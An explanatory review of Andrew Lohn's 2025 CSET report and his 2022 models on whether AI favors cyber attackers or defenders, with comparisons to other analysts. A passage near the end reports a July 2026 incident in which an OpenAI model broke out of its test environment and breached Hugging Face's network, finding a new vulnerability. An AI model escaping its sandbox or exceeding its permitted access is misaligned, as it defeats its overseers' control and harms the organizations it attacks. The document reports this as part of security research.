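# Andrew Lohn's 2025 report on whether AI will favor cyber attackers or defenders

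## What did Andrew Lohn set out to find, and how?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help both attackers, who break into computers to steal data, extort money or shut services down, and defenders, who try to keep them out or limit the harm. Scholars of war have long used the term offense-defense balance for how far conditions favor attacking over defending. In May 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published Andrew Lohn's policy brief *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, on how AI might change that balance in computer networks. Lohn leads CSET's CyberAI Project, according to the USCC (2026), a commission that advises the US Congress on China. He served on the staff of the US National Security Council in 2023 and 2024 and earlier led research on cybersecurity and AI at the RAND Corporation.

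The brief is short and mostly gives conclusions. The reasoning is in a companion paper of more than seventy pages, Lohn (2025), *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, which CSET dates to April 17, 2025. The United Kingdom's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funded that paper.

### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or method for using it. Attackers can easily reuse exploits that others developed. In 2017, for example, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine) both reused a leaked exploit called EternalBlue.

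A patch is a change that removes or blocks a flaw. Lohn notes that installing a patch on every affected machine, called patch deployment, often takes much longer than writing it, because an update can force restarts, slow a system down or break it. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many sectors.

Defense in depth means using several separate defenses, all of which an attacker must get past. An intruder may have to reach a machine without triggering the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and then copy files out without tripping a system that looks for unusual behavior. The layers can either slow the intruder until somebody notices or put up so many barriers that no single campaign gets through them all. Sometimes an attacker still needs only one flaw. Heartbleed, a vulnerability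 that researchers documented in 2014, exposed users' private information on websites whose servers held everybody's data and had few other barriers.

Provable security is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated security property, given stated assumptions. If the proof is right and the assumptions hold, no attacker can break that property. A proof about software typically assumes that the hardware underneath behaves correctly, so defenders still have to protect the hardware, though this is a smaller job than protecting everything. As of spring 2025, only a few small pieces of software and hardware had such proofs. Most encryption had none, although experts believed it was hard to break.

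### From armies to networks

The theory of the offense-defense balance goes back to Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that steps that make one state safer tend to make its neighbors less safe, so even states with no wish to expand can frighten each other into arming. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defense has the advantage over offense, or when defensive forces look different from offensive ones, so that a state can protect itself without appearing to threaten anyone.

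Lohn measured advantage in two ways. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, which matters most for arms races. The second is whether a state does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces that already exist, which matters most in a crisis.

A common rule of thumb in ground war is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. Many writers on cyber conflict believe that in cyberspace, by contrast, the attacker has the advantage. In *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* (2024), Huntley and Shives listed the reasons for this view: network defenses have many vulnerabilities, attacks move fast, distance hardly matters, victims struggle to identify the source, and a society that depends on computers offers plenty of targets. They also noted objections to it, which are that attackers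 need detailed, current intelligence, which costs money, that defenders can absorb some successful attacks and carry on, and that cyberspace is man-made, so its owners can rebuild it far more freely than an army can reshape physical terrain.

Jervis's other condition is hard to meet in cyber conflict. Huntley and Shives point out that a state can develop offensive cyber tools almost invisibly, so its rivals learn little from seeing none. They think asking which side "dominates" is too simple outside a particular context and period, and that strategists should ask how cyber technologies shift the advantage in a state's overall military posture. Lohn quotes this passage and asks the same question about AI.

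An earlier case study shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton examined Stuxnet, the cyber operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. She argued that any measurement has to include the value of an operation as well as its cost to both sides. According to the Belfer Center's summary, she estimated that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and achieved relatively little, although it is usually remembered as a triumph of offense.

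### Why Lohn declines to define one balance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the balance as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders". Lohn finds any such definition incomplete because it doesn't specify what kind of advantage it means. In the companion paper, he considers several kinds, and they lead to different conclusions.

Defenders as a group outspend attackers, which some analysts read as a sign of offensive advantage, but estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by a factor of a million. The evidence on damage is also mixed: financial losses have been large, while military effects have mostly been small and reversible, though Lohn adds that this may understate the value of long-running espionage. Coercion and stability can move in opposite directions. A small country with cheap cyber tools may gain influence by threatening a richer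 country's many digital targets, while the same tools act as a "pressure release valve" that makes serious attacks less likely. Lohn also counts inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords or work in a building with no internet connection, as a sign that the balance leans further toward offense than people would like.

Lohn gives the example of AI making every cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders spend far more than attackers today, so they would save more and gain if judged by cost. But attackers could use their savings to launch more attacks. If those extra attacks led to more stolen data but fewer or shorter failures of critical systems, a bank worried about its customer records and a power company worried about blackouts could reasonably disagree about who had won.

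Whether AI favors attackers or defenders also depends on who they are. Lohn distinguishes six kinds of attacker (states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated "hacktivists", thrill seekers and insiders) and five kinds of defender, from national governments to individuals. A tool that helps a large bank against criminals may not help a rural water utility against a foreign intelligence service.

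Lohn asks only which way AI will shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and leaves open who is ahead today. He reasons that the aim is to push the balance toward defense whichever side leads. This seems sensible, but it limits what any answer can mean, because AI could help defenders more than attackers and still leave attackers ahead if they started with a large enough lead.

### Collecting the arguments

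Lohn reviewed the literature and talked or corresponded with some of its prominent authors, including Jason Healey, Bruce Schneier and Brandon Valeriano. From the literature he extracted nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do.

| Arguments for a defensive advantage | Arguments for an offensive advantage |
|---|---|
| Defenders shape the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
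| Defenders can build in resilience | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can observe their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can supply their own computing power on the spot | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get past every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders need their systems to stay reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defenders face more bureaucracy |
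| Attacks risk escalation | Defenders repeat the same weakness in many places |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defenders depend on shared parts whose failure spreads |

The rows do not form pairs, and some entries look contradictory at first. The familiar slogans "attackers must get past every defense" and "attackers need only one success" are compatible because the first describes a single campaign, in which one slip at any layer can expose the intruder, and the second describes a series of campaigns.

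To these eighteen he added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, from a then-forthcoming paper by Healey, Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. Typical propositions are that cyber tactics move at network speed, that cyberspace has fuzzy borders, and that deterrence is difficult. An earlier version of the list, in Jervis and Healey's 2019 brochure *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict*, has 45 propositions. The three additions in Lohn's version concern failures common to the whole internet, the advantage of controlling many devices, and the advantage of operating persistently.

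Jervis and Healey described such dynamics as "what we tell ourselves is true about conflict" and complained that strategists pick out a few and ignore the rest, which is a good reason to work from a long list. They also separated fixed features, such as network speed, from features that can change. Tracing attacks to their source, for instance, had already become far easier by 2019. AI has more room to alter the features that can change.

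Lohn took each argument as published and asked whether AI would strengthen, weaken or alter it, without judging whether the argument was valid. This let him avoid a decades-long debate, but it also treats sound and doubtful arguments alike. One of the 48 propositions is that attackers have an overall advantage, which is what the other arguments are supposed to help decide.

### How good the AI is, and who has it

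AI's effect on any of these arguments depends on how capable it becomes, so Lohn described four levels of capability. The lowest, "status quo", describes AI in spring 2025 and is now out of date. At that point, AI helped experts find vulnerabilities, programmers write more code, and defenders work through the many alerts they received each day. It made too many errors to run without supervision or to help unskilled people very much. His evidence included a November 2024 post from Google's Project Zero team about Big Sleep, a project that used large language models to find vulnerabilities in real-world code, and a 2025 paper by Brian Singer and colleagues on whether such models could carry out multistage network attacks. Lohn acknowledged that progress might stall near this level as developers ran into limits on computing power, money and human-written data.

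At the second level, "reliable and independent", AI no longer needs step-by-step guidance or a person to check each important output, so it can work at a speed and scale that human supervisors could not match. Lohn expected routine tasks to reach this level first because they have plenty of data and written instructions. "Expert" AI equals the best people even at rare tasks with few examples to learn from, and can devise its own plan from a general instruction. A small hospital could then have defenders as good as a large bank's, and a mediocre criminal group could have the skills of a state hacking team.

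At the fourth level, "hard limits", AI surpasses every human expert but is still bound by mathematics and physics. It cannot guess a random password faster than its computing power allows, copy data out faster than the connection can carry it, or directly break software that has a correct security proof. Lohn mentions AI that breaks such limits but sets it aside, because it is hard to reason about an intelligence that by definition has no limits. He thinks a very capable system is more likely to find an unexpected way around the assumptions behind a limit than to break the limit itself.

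AI's abilities may not all advance through these levels together. Lohn gives the example of a future in which AI discovers vulnerabilities at an expert level while code generators remain at the status quo. Defenders would then face a stream of new flaws without an AI they could trust to write the fixes.

Access is the other variable, and here he describes three scenarios:

- **Controlled access.** One or a few organizations hold the best systems and restrict their use, perhaps because training costs too much for anyone else, or because good cyber tools require classified data.
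- **Limited control.** A few providers still run the capable systems, and can refuse customers or log what they do, but the number of users makes policing difficult and a banned customer can go to a less scrupulous provider.
- **Proliferation.** Capable models spread widely, through open release or cheap imitation, and nobody can do much to restrict or even observe their use.

A fast, cheap model may outperform a more capable one where speed or volume decides the outcome, and some tasks are simple enough that the more capable model has no advantage.

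### Working through the list

For the analysis, Lohn used what he calls structured brainstorming. He listed seven possible strengths of AI (speed, round-the-clock availability, access to expertise, scalability, handling complex data from many sources, accuracy, and willingness to do dull work) and six weaknesses (loss of human skills, bias, security flaws in the AI itself, opacity, poor understanding of human preferences, and confident falsehoods). He used these traits as prompts and did not assert that AI would have all of them; some of them conflict. He took an argument, considered the prompts that seemed relevant, and wrote down how AI might change the argument.

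His treatment of "attackers need only one success" is the best example of his procedure. Under the prompt "access to expertise", he imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million likely attack methods, and a much weaker offensive AI that comes up with a thousand. If the defender has missed any one of the thousand, the attacker has a way in. Lohn gives no formula, but we can calculate the odds if we assume that the attacker draws methods independently and at random from a pool of which the defender has covered a share *c*. The chance that the defender has covered all thousand is then *c* to the power of 1,000. With 99.9 percent coverage, that is about 37 percent, so the attacker still finds an opening about 63 percent of the time.

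He then questions the assumption of a random draw. A superior AI might find everything that an inferior one finds and more, in which case attackers would need an equally capable system to succeed. A campaign may also need several working methods, and each failed attempt risks revealing one. The argument depends on how much the two systems' discoveries overlap, which brainstorming cannot determine.

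Coverage is uneven elsewhere. Lohn examines far fewer than the 792 possible combinations of 66 arguments, four levels of AI progress and three access scenarios. He gives each of the eighteen arguments about advantage zero to three headings from his lists of strengths and weaknesses, and brings in the levels of AI progress where they seem to matter. He then merges recurring ideas and sorts them into five groups, which gives 44 expected effects.

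The report presents one experienced analyst's reasoning, though Lohn consulted others. He attached no weights to the arguments and no probabilities to the levels or scenarios, so readers can't add up the effects to work out which side gains overall. Finding nine arguments for each side doesn't show that the two are evenly matched. He acknowledged most of these limits. He thought it likely that his review had missed some aspects of the balance, called the evaluations "preliminary and uncertain", and wrote that each element deserved its own thorough report.

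## Does the report expect AI to help attackers or defenders more?

In the CSET brief, Lohn argues that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers if AI reliably does the many tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and if defenders keep up as AI speeds the discovery of new vulnerabilities and attack methods. Defenders could then make the most of their ability to slow attackers down. He calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

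The companion paper's 44 expected effects fall into five categories, which differ in which side they seem to favor and why. The number of effects in a category doesn't indicate how important it is.

### What there is to attack and defend

Eleven effects concern the digital ecosystem, meaning the software, devices and networks that people attack and defend. AI helps programmers write more code, so defenders will have more to protect, and some of it may be hard to read. But AI can also help defenders by explaining unfamiliar code. If a few AI systems write much of the world's software, a mistake they repeat could put the same flaw into thousands of products. Lohn notes, however, that developers can tell an AI to vary its output, which is hard to do with human programmers who copy from the same websites.

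Organizations are also building AI into their own systems. This can remove human weak links, but AI models are easy to deceive, and hackers can take direct control of a machine, which they cannot do to a person. If a self-driving car has no steering wheel, nobody can take over after an attacker compromises its software. AI models can also be valuable targets. A government normally keeps its secrets in separate compartments, but a thief who copied a model trained on all of them would get nearly everything at once.

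AI may also change how networks are structured. On iPhones, a small model handles what it can on the phone and sends only harder requests to OpenAI, which leaves fewer outside connections to defend. If most information passed through a few AI companies, defenders could concentrate on protecting those companies, but a failure at one would affect far more people.

Lohn expects these trends to change how attackers and defenders compete without favoring either side. The outcome depends on whether designers and buyers keep critical parts secure despite the pressure to add AI, leave people able to step in during a crisis, and avoid putting too much information or control in one place.

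### Hardening systems before an attack

Defenders have the most to gain in hardening, or making systems more difficult to break into, which accounts for ten of the report's effects. Much of this work is easy, but there is too much of it. For example, one US standard for securing information systems runs to almost 500 pages. AI could carry out the instructions in such standards, clean up old code, list the machines on a network and stage practice attacks. Lohn thinks small organizations would benefit more than major software companies, which already employ skilled security teams.

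Lohn expects AI to harden systems overall unless it finds new vulnerabilities faster than AI-assisted defenders can deal with them. Faster discovery helps attackers, especially when the vulnerabilities are hard to patch. A flaw in a chip, for example, may have no simple fix, and a software workaround may slow the machine so much that its owner accepts the risk instead.

How hard it is for defenders to keep up depends partly on how much attackers gain from needing only one success. In Lohn's example, a defender has a million fixes and an attacker has a thousand methods. The attacker has a 63 percent chance of an opening, but only if their AIs search independently. The chance falls to zero if the stronger AI finds everything that the weaker one finds.

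When the searches partly overlap, the attacker's chance falls in between. Suppose the defender's AI is certain to have found 900 of the attacker's thousand flaws and has a 99.9 percent chance of having found each of the other 100. The attacker's chance of an opening is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. Attackers who need several openings are less likely to succeed. Even with fully independent searches, the chance of finding at least two is about 26 percent, and of finding at least three about 8 percent.

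The answer also depends on the attacker's goal. Defenders may only need to hold out until a crisis ends or until they have finalized the data an attacker wants to corrupt. A spy who wants to stay inside a network for years may have to break in again after every expulsion.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the owners of affected machines install a fix, and that fix has to be reliable. A bad patch can do as much damage as an attack, as the CrowdStrike outage showed, so administrators have to be more cautious than attackers, who can tolerate more failures.

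An AI that only writes patches faster would give administrators more patches to install. Lohn sees more room for AI to help by testing patches and predicting how they will affect a particular organization's systems. If patches are delayed by a shortage of staff, an AI that can reliably work through a list would be enough. Judging side effects across a complicated network may take expert-level AI. Improving on the patches that major companies issue may take AI that is better than any human, since experts already write them.

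### During an intrusion

Eight effects concern tactics, the moves that each side makes once an attack is under way. Many of these moves already happen at machine speed, and attackers often go slowly on purpose to avoid notice. AI can speed up slower jobs, such as writing exploits and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). It may also let each intruding program choose its own actions, so that defenders face many programs that behave differently instead of identical copies. Defenders can respond by building in delays, such as limiting suspicious connections or requiring a person to approve the deletion or encryption of important files.

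Defenders may also have better AI than intruders during an attack. They can run large models on their own machines and give them as much data as they like. An intruder must either run AI on the victim's computers or exchange data with a remote server, and doing much of either may raise an alarm, so the intruder may have to use a smaller, weaker model. In Lohn's example, a defender could easily scan a gigabyte of software for vulnerabilities, while an intruder could not scan it or send it elsewhere without risking detection.

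This advantage disappears when attackers can work offline. They can download open-source software, whose code is public, search it for flaws on a powerful private computer, and have an exploit ready before they attack. The advantage would also shrink if capable models became small enough to run unnoticed on ordinary machines.

Defenders may not win even where they have the better model, because the two sides do different tasks. For example, an attacker may try to hide inside a running program, while a defender has to spot and stop the intruder there. Lohn thinks researchers will probably have to compare the two sides task by task.

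How much defenders gain from AI depends on its reliability. A defensive AI agent that wrongly shuts down machines causes disruption that an attacker could have caused, and attackers may learn to trick it into these shutdowns.

### Who attacks, and whether anyone can identify them

The smallest category, incentives and opportunities, has four effects. AI could give terrorists, criminals and lone individuals better tools that are easier to use. It could make attacks harder to trace by removing clues such as coding style, language and working hours, and by imitating other hacking groups. Investigators could use AI to connect scattered evidence, but Lohn predicts that they will still rely mostly on intercepted communications, who owns the computers involved, and motive.

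The newcomers' success depends on how well defenders harden their systems. If AI helps defenders close known vulnerabilities, tools that exploit them become much less useful, however easy they are to use. Tools that discover new vulnerabilities would be far more dangerous, because they would give ordinary criminals an ability that only the most advanced states have today. Limiting access could help, and Lohn suggests that even rival countries might agree to keep such tools from terrorists.

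### Why strategy favors attackers

Strategy, with 11 effects, is the category where Lohn sees advantages going to attackers. The first is shorter preparation. A missile strike can happen in minutes or hours and a ground invasion in days or weeks, but a cyber operation may take months to prepare. If AI cut that to days, commanders could use cyberattacks in an unforeseen crisis. Lohn argues that this would improve the attacker's strategic position even if AI sped up defense more. AI can therefore help defenders in everyday security while making cyberattacks more useful to states in war.

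Attackers could also make more attempts. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts have about a 64 percent chance of at least one success. This matters most to an attacker who doesn't need a particular target. Someone who only wants to cause havoc in a region could attack the police station, a dam, the electric grid and the fire department at once and hope one attack works.

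The third advantage is faster replacement of lost tools. When defenders discover an intrusion, they can expel the attacker and share what they learned, which may make the same tools useless elsewhere. Attackers therefore have reason to hold back their best tools. If AI can quickly build new ones and regain access, each loss sets them back less.

Several things limit how much AI can help attackers. One slow step, such as creating convincing false accounts, can hold up a whole campaign. People will probably want to keep control of strategic decisions, and Lohn doubts that even very capable AI could settle disputes among officials who want different things. More attempts also give defenders more chances to trace the attacker, and they raise the risk of hitting the wrong target or provoking retaliation. Defenders might capture an AI attack agent and test what it would do, but its owner could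 change its instructions afterwards.

Hardening could still make most attacks fail, and Lohn concludes that new attackers may then find AI tools less valuable than they hope. He points out that if hardening falls short, attackers may not even need to attack, because defenders might shut down a valuable service they no longer believe they can protect.

### A possible sequence

Lohn comes closest to a forecast in a short passage on how easily newcomers can take up cyberattacks. He describes a possible progression in three stages, which follow the levels of AI capability:

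1. Reliable AI defenders spread widely and harden systems enough that equally reliable AI attackers struggle.
2. Expert AI attackers spread, and may have the advantage over expert AI defenders.
3. Superhuman AI helps build defenses that even superhuman attackers find difficult to overcome.

The first stage rests on the idea that routine work can close many known security holes. The second rests on a common belief among security specialists that the best hackers can breach any target given enough time. Lohn questions this belief, which depends on a large supply of undiscovered flaws. If defenders' AI found and fixed most of them, even expert attackers could find no way in. In the third stage, AI may make provably secure software much more common, leaving attackers fewer places to search.

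Lohn gives no dates for the stages, and he assumes that the two sides have AI of similar ability. If he is right about the order of the stages, defenders could do well for a few years and still be in danger later.

### Other answers

Caleb Withers is more worried about the future in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far, but that this could change because the best AI is becoming expensive to run, AI may automate whole attacks, and unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers. He says he gives more space to the case that AI could favor attackers because such a shift would be so serious, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

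The point about cost challenges Lohn's claim that defenders can supply their own computing power. If a thorough AI search costs $1,000 per program, a company with 5,000 programs must spend $5 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick 50 and spend $50,000. The argument is strong for software that only one company uses but weaker for widely used software, where one search and one fix can protect every user. Withers also reports that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so the problem mainly applies to the newest and most capable systems.

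Withers and Lohn both warn that automation could make intruders harder to catch. Defenders often detect intruders by noticing their messages to a human controller, and an AI agent that makes its own decisions would need to send fewer. The agent would still need somewhere to run, so Lohn's point about limited computing power on the victim's machines applies. Withers and Lohn also make nearly the same argument about reliability, but their works are not fully independent, since Withers thanks Lohn for his input.

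Withers also asks whether stronger AI systems find every vulnerability that weaker ones find. He notes that this is not true of human researchers, and he wants evaluators to test it for AI. That test would provide the overlap figure missing from Lohn's example of the million and the thousand.

In *How Will AI Change Cyber Operations?*, an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, Jenny Jun (2024), then Lohn's colleague at CSET, argued for asking which targets AI will leave more exposed instead of seeking an overall verdict. A company that uses AI to find a flaw before releasing a product can fix it cheaply, but if someone finds the same flaw after thousands of organizations have installed the product, patching may take months or years, and attackers benefit in the meantime.

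Jun made a similar point about attackers. In an IBM study, AI took five minutes to produce a phishing email (a message that tricks people into clicking a harmful link), while human specialists took 16 hours, though slightly fewer people clicked on the AI's version. Saving that time is worth a lower click rate to a criminal who emails many people, but not to a spy who wants to reach one office unnoticed.

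Her approach is more useful for advising a hospital or a software company than any overall verdict, and Lohn agrees that the broad question has no single answer. But some decisions affect everyone at once, such as whether to release a powerful hacking tool to the public. A government or company making that decision has to weigh the total benefit to defenders against the total benefit to attackers.

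Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity scholar at Georgia Tech, argued in *Deception and Detection* (2025) that AI favors defense because it is good at recognizing patterns, which defenders need, but poor at the creative deception attackers need. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026), he added that attackers have a short-term opportunity because many organizations are slow to adopt AI defenses, but that defenders will gain the advantage as adoption spreads.

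This seems to reverse Lohn's order, in which defenders do well first and expert attackers may overtake them later, partly because Maschmeyer looks at how quickly organizations adopt AI, while Lohn looks at how capable it becomes and starts after defensive AI has already spread. Attackers could gain while adoption lags, lose ground as defenders catch up, and gain again when expert AI arrives.

Lohn and Maschmeyer disagree more directly about which organizations will benefit most. Lohn expects AI to help small organizations most because it gives them skills they could not afford to hire. Maschmeyer expects the largest organizations to gain most because they have more data for training defensive AI, and he thinks small and medium-sized firms will be the most attractive targets. If security companies can train good defenses on data from all their customers and sell those defenses cheaply, small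 firms may not need much data of their own.

Maschmeyer's main example is an intrusion in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. It took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face detected it almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents. This supports his view that AI attackers can be fast but easy to notice. But the model also discovered a previously unknown vulnerability by itself and breached a large company's network, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI isn't creative enough for offense.

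### Can a conditional answer be wrong?

One might object that no outcome could prove Lohn wrong. If attackers gain more, he can say that defenders failed to meet his conditions. Seven of the 44 effects could also go either way, such as "increase or decrease systematic vulnerabilities" and "improve or reduce decision quality".

Lohn says he aims to help decision-makers prepare and to give researchers a list of questions to investigate, not to settle whether AI will leave offense or defense ahead. For this, the conditions are more useful than a forecast that defenders will win, because they identify what defenders need to change.

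Lohn also predicts that there will be more code to protect, that unskilled attackers will find it easier to get started, and that aggressors will gain strategically. Each of these predictions could prove false. His main verdict is also testable if researchers measure its conditions separately from the result. It would be wrong if AI handled defensive tasks reliably and defenders patched new vulnerabilities as fast as AI found them, yet attackers still gained more.

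However, Lohn sets no thresholds. He doesn't say how often an AI can make mistakes before a hospital should stop it from installing patches unsupervised, or how many days of delay would count as failing to keep up.

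## What do Lohn's mathematical models show, and what changed between 2022 and 2025?

Lohn had tried to quantify some of these questions before the 2025 brief. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), written with his CSET colleague Krystal Jackson, mathematically models phishing, vulnerability discovery, and the race between patching and exploitation. Lohn and Jackson varied the inputs to match possible advances in technology and looked at how the results changed. They wanted people who argue about AI and security to state their assumptions clearly enough for others to dispute them, and did not trust the math to give precise projections.

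Lohn and Jackson took their inputs from sources published between 2003 and 2021, so the relationships between the numbers now matter more than the numbers themselves.

### Phishing

An attacker who sends phishing emails to an organization needs at least one person to click and nobody to raise the alarm. Each extra message improves the first chance and worsens the second. Lohn and Jackson multiplied the two:

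Chance of an undetected intrusion = [1 − (1 − c)ᴺ] × (1 − a)ᴺ

Here N is the number of messages, c is the chance that a recipient clicks, and a is the chance that a person or program flags a given message. They assumed that one flagged message lets defenders find all the others.

For ordinary phishing without AI, they assumed that 3 percent of recipients click, 1.5 percent report the message, and software catches 1 percent. The attacker does best by sending 26 messages, which gives a 28 percent chance of getting in unnoticed. They assumed that if AI could write as well as a person who tailors each email to its target, 30 percent would click and only 0.5 percent would report the message. Nine messages would then give an 84 percent chance. If software also improved enough to catch 25 percent of messages, the attacker's best chance would fall back to 28 percent, from sending two messages.

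The jump to 84 percent matters more for organizations that nobody would previously have bothered to research than for those that skilled attackers already target, since a person can write nine good emails without AI. The return to 28 percent depends on a big improvement in detection, which Lohn and Jackson admitted might be optimistic because software had struggled to recognize AI-written text. If software caught 5 percent of messages, the attacker would still have a 63 percent chance by the same formula.

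### Searches that run dry and searches that don't

For vulnerability discovery, Lohn and Jackson used a formula for how many new flaws a searcher finds per week:

R = C × t⁻ᵅ

C is roughly the starting rate, t is the number of weeks spent searching, and α (alpha) measures how quickly new flaws become harder to find. The total found between the first week and week T is C/(1 − α) × (T¹⁻ᵅ − 1). When α is above 1, the term with T in it shrinks toward zero and the total approaches a ceiling of C/(α − 1). When α is below 1, the total grows without limit, although finds become rarer.

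Simple fuzzing, which feeds software random variations of an input until something crashes, had an α between 2 and 4 in the experiments Lohn and Jackson used. People in bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, had an α of about 0.4 as a group. Lohn and Jackson compared both with two hypothetical AI systems, one ten times faster than the people and one more inventive, with an α ten times smaller. The table gives totals calculated from their formula, taking "ten times faster" to mean doing ten weeks of searching in one week.

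| Searcher | Flaws found after week 1, by one year | By ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer (C = 85.5, α = 3) | 43 | 43 |
| Bug bounty hunters (C = 6, α = 0.4) | 97 | 420 |
| AI that is ten times faster | 390 | 1,700 |
| AI that is more inventive (α = 0.04) | 270 | 2,500 |

The fuzzer initially finds flaws 14 times as fast as the people, but the people overtake it after about 16 weeks. The comparison is rough because the fuzzer and the people searched different software, and C depends on how many flaws the software has as well as on the searcher's skill.

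Speed is most useful to a developer who searches for flaws before releasing a product. An inventive searcher keeps finding flaws for years after release, when patching can be very slow, as Jun pointed out. Lohn and Jackson therefore thought more inventive tools could help attackers more than defenders.

The formula must eventually fail, since no program has infinitely many flaws. Lohn and Jackson acknowledged this but saw no sign that human searchers were close to the limit. In the 2025 report, Lohn is more open to the possibility that defenders could find most of the flaws.

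Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, looks like the inventive searcher in some respects. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes 27-year-old bugs that millions of automated tests and many human experts had missed. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory writes that the model found thousands of serious flaws across the major operating systems and browsers. But a high C could explain a large number of initial discoveries as easily as a low α could. To tell which was responsible, researchers would have to keep running the same model on the same software and measure how quickly its discoveries declined.

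### The patching race

The third model starts when somebody discloses a vulnerability. A machine is exposed if an exploit exists and its owner hasn't installed a patch, so Lohn and Jackson multiplied the chance that an exploit exists by the share of machines still unpatched. Exposure peaks at 41 percent of machines on day 55, when attackers have exploits for about 52 percent of vulnerabilities and about 78 percent of machines are unpatched. After a year, it has fallen to 8.5 percent.

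The delay comes mainly from installing patches. In the data that Lohn and Jackson used, developers had written 78 percent of patches before the vulnerability became public, and the model covers only the other 22 percent. Developers usually finished even those within weeks, but owners took about 100 days to install half of the available patches.

The effect of each possible advance is easiest to see at day 100. These figures come from putting Lohn and Jackson's inputs back into their formulas:

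| Advance | Machines exposed at day 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Developers write patches instantly | 31% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% |
| Both | 50% |
| Owners install patches five times faster | 10% |
| All three | 3% |

If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, attackers would gain, because people would still take time to install the patches. Installing patches faster helps defenders far more than writing them faster. CSET's *Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary of the study, reports that installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about a quarter and bring a decrease of "400 percent" at day 100, which can only mean a fourfold reduction.

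The model's main limitation is that its exploit timelines date from before AI could write much of an exploit. If attackers now need hours or days to write one, the real situation is closer to the 60 percent row than to the 37 percent row. Owners may install patches faster than they once did, too. The model also leaves out faulty patches like CrowdStrike's.

### From calculation to a wider view

In the 2025 CSET brief, Lohn cites the mathematics of the 2022 study in an endnote to a warning that AI could find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can handle them. He doesn't present the brief as a revision of that study or rerun its models with newer data.

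Two of Lohn's earlier conclusions remain. He still treats patch deployment as the bottleneck, and he recommends funding live patching, which updates a system without shutting it down. He and Jessica Ji, another CSET researcher, made the same point in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), arguing that AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but that making sure the patches work and getting them onto important systems is harder. Lohn also still sees inventive discovery as the main danger. The brief's worst case for defenders is AI that becomes good at finding new vulnerabilities or new ways to attack.

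In 2025 Lohn replaced the three calculations from 2022 with a survey of 66 arguments. Phishing, the subject of one of the 2022 models, doesn't come up in the 2025 brief. The AI in the 2022 study speeds up particular jobs, such as writing an email or an exploit. By 2025 Lohn was also considering agents that plan and carry out whole attacks or defenses.

Reliability was a side remark in 2022 but became a central condition in 2025. Lohn and Jackson had noted that organizations hesitate to change their systems without assurance that an update is stable, but their model represents this only as a long average delay. In the 2025 report, Lohn examines the reason for the delay and asks whether AI could remove it by testing patches. Provable security, which the 2022 paper doesn't discuss, offers an alternative to fixing flaws one at a time, which may never eliminate them all if searchers keep finding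 more.

The wider view covers more of what decides real attacks, but only the 2022 model can give defenders a numerical target. In that model, if AI produced both exploits and patches instantly, owners would have to install patches about 1.4 times as fast as before to keep exposure at day 100 from rising above 37 percent. Exposure in the first weeks would still be much higher than before.

### How many layers are enough?

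Lohn returned to mathematics in 2025 for one part of the argument. The brief calls layered defenses "promising" against large numbers of intelligent attackers and supports this with a separate paper, Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025).

A worm can attack a million machines, but it tries the same thing each time, so a defense that stops one copy usually stops them all. Lohn considered what would happen if AI made every attempt different. In his simplest model, a target has n layers of defense, each layer fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts. The chance of at least one breach is:

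L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

An attempt succeeds only if every layer fails, which has probability pⁿ for n layers that each fail with probability p. Suppose the layers are poor, each failing 43 percent of the time, and the defender will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach. Ten layers can then withstand about five attempts, twenty about 21,000, and thirty about 99 million. Each new layer multiplies the number of attempts the defense can withstand by about 2.3, so a defender can offset a huge increase in attacks with a modest number of extra layers.

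The same formula shows why originality matters. A million independent attempts against the ten-layer target are almost certain to succeed, but a worm that makes a million identical attempts has about a 0.02 percent chance, the same as a single attempt.

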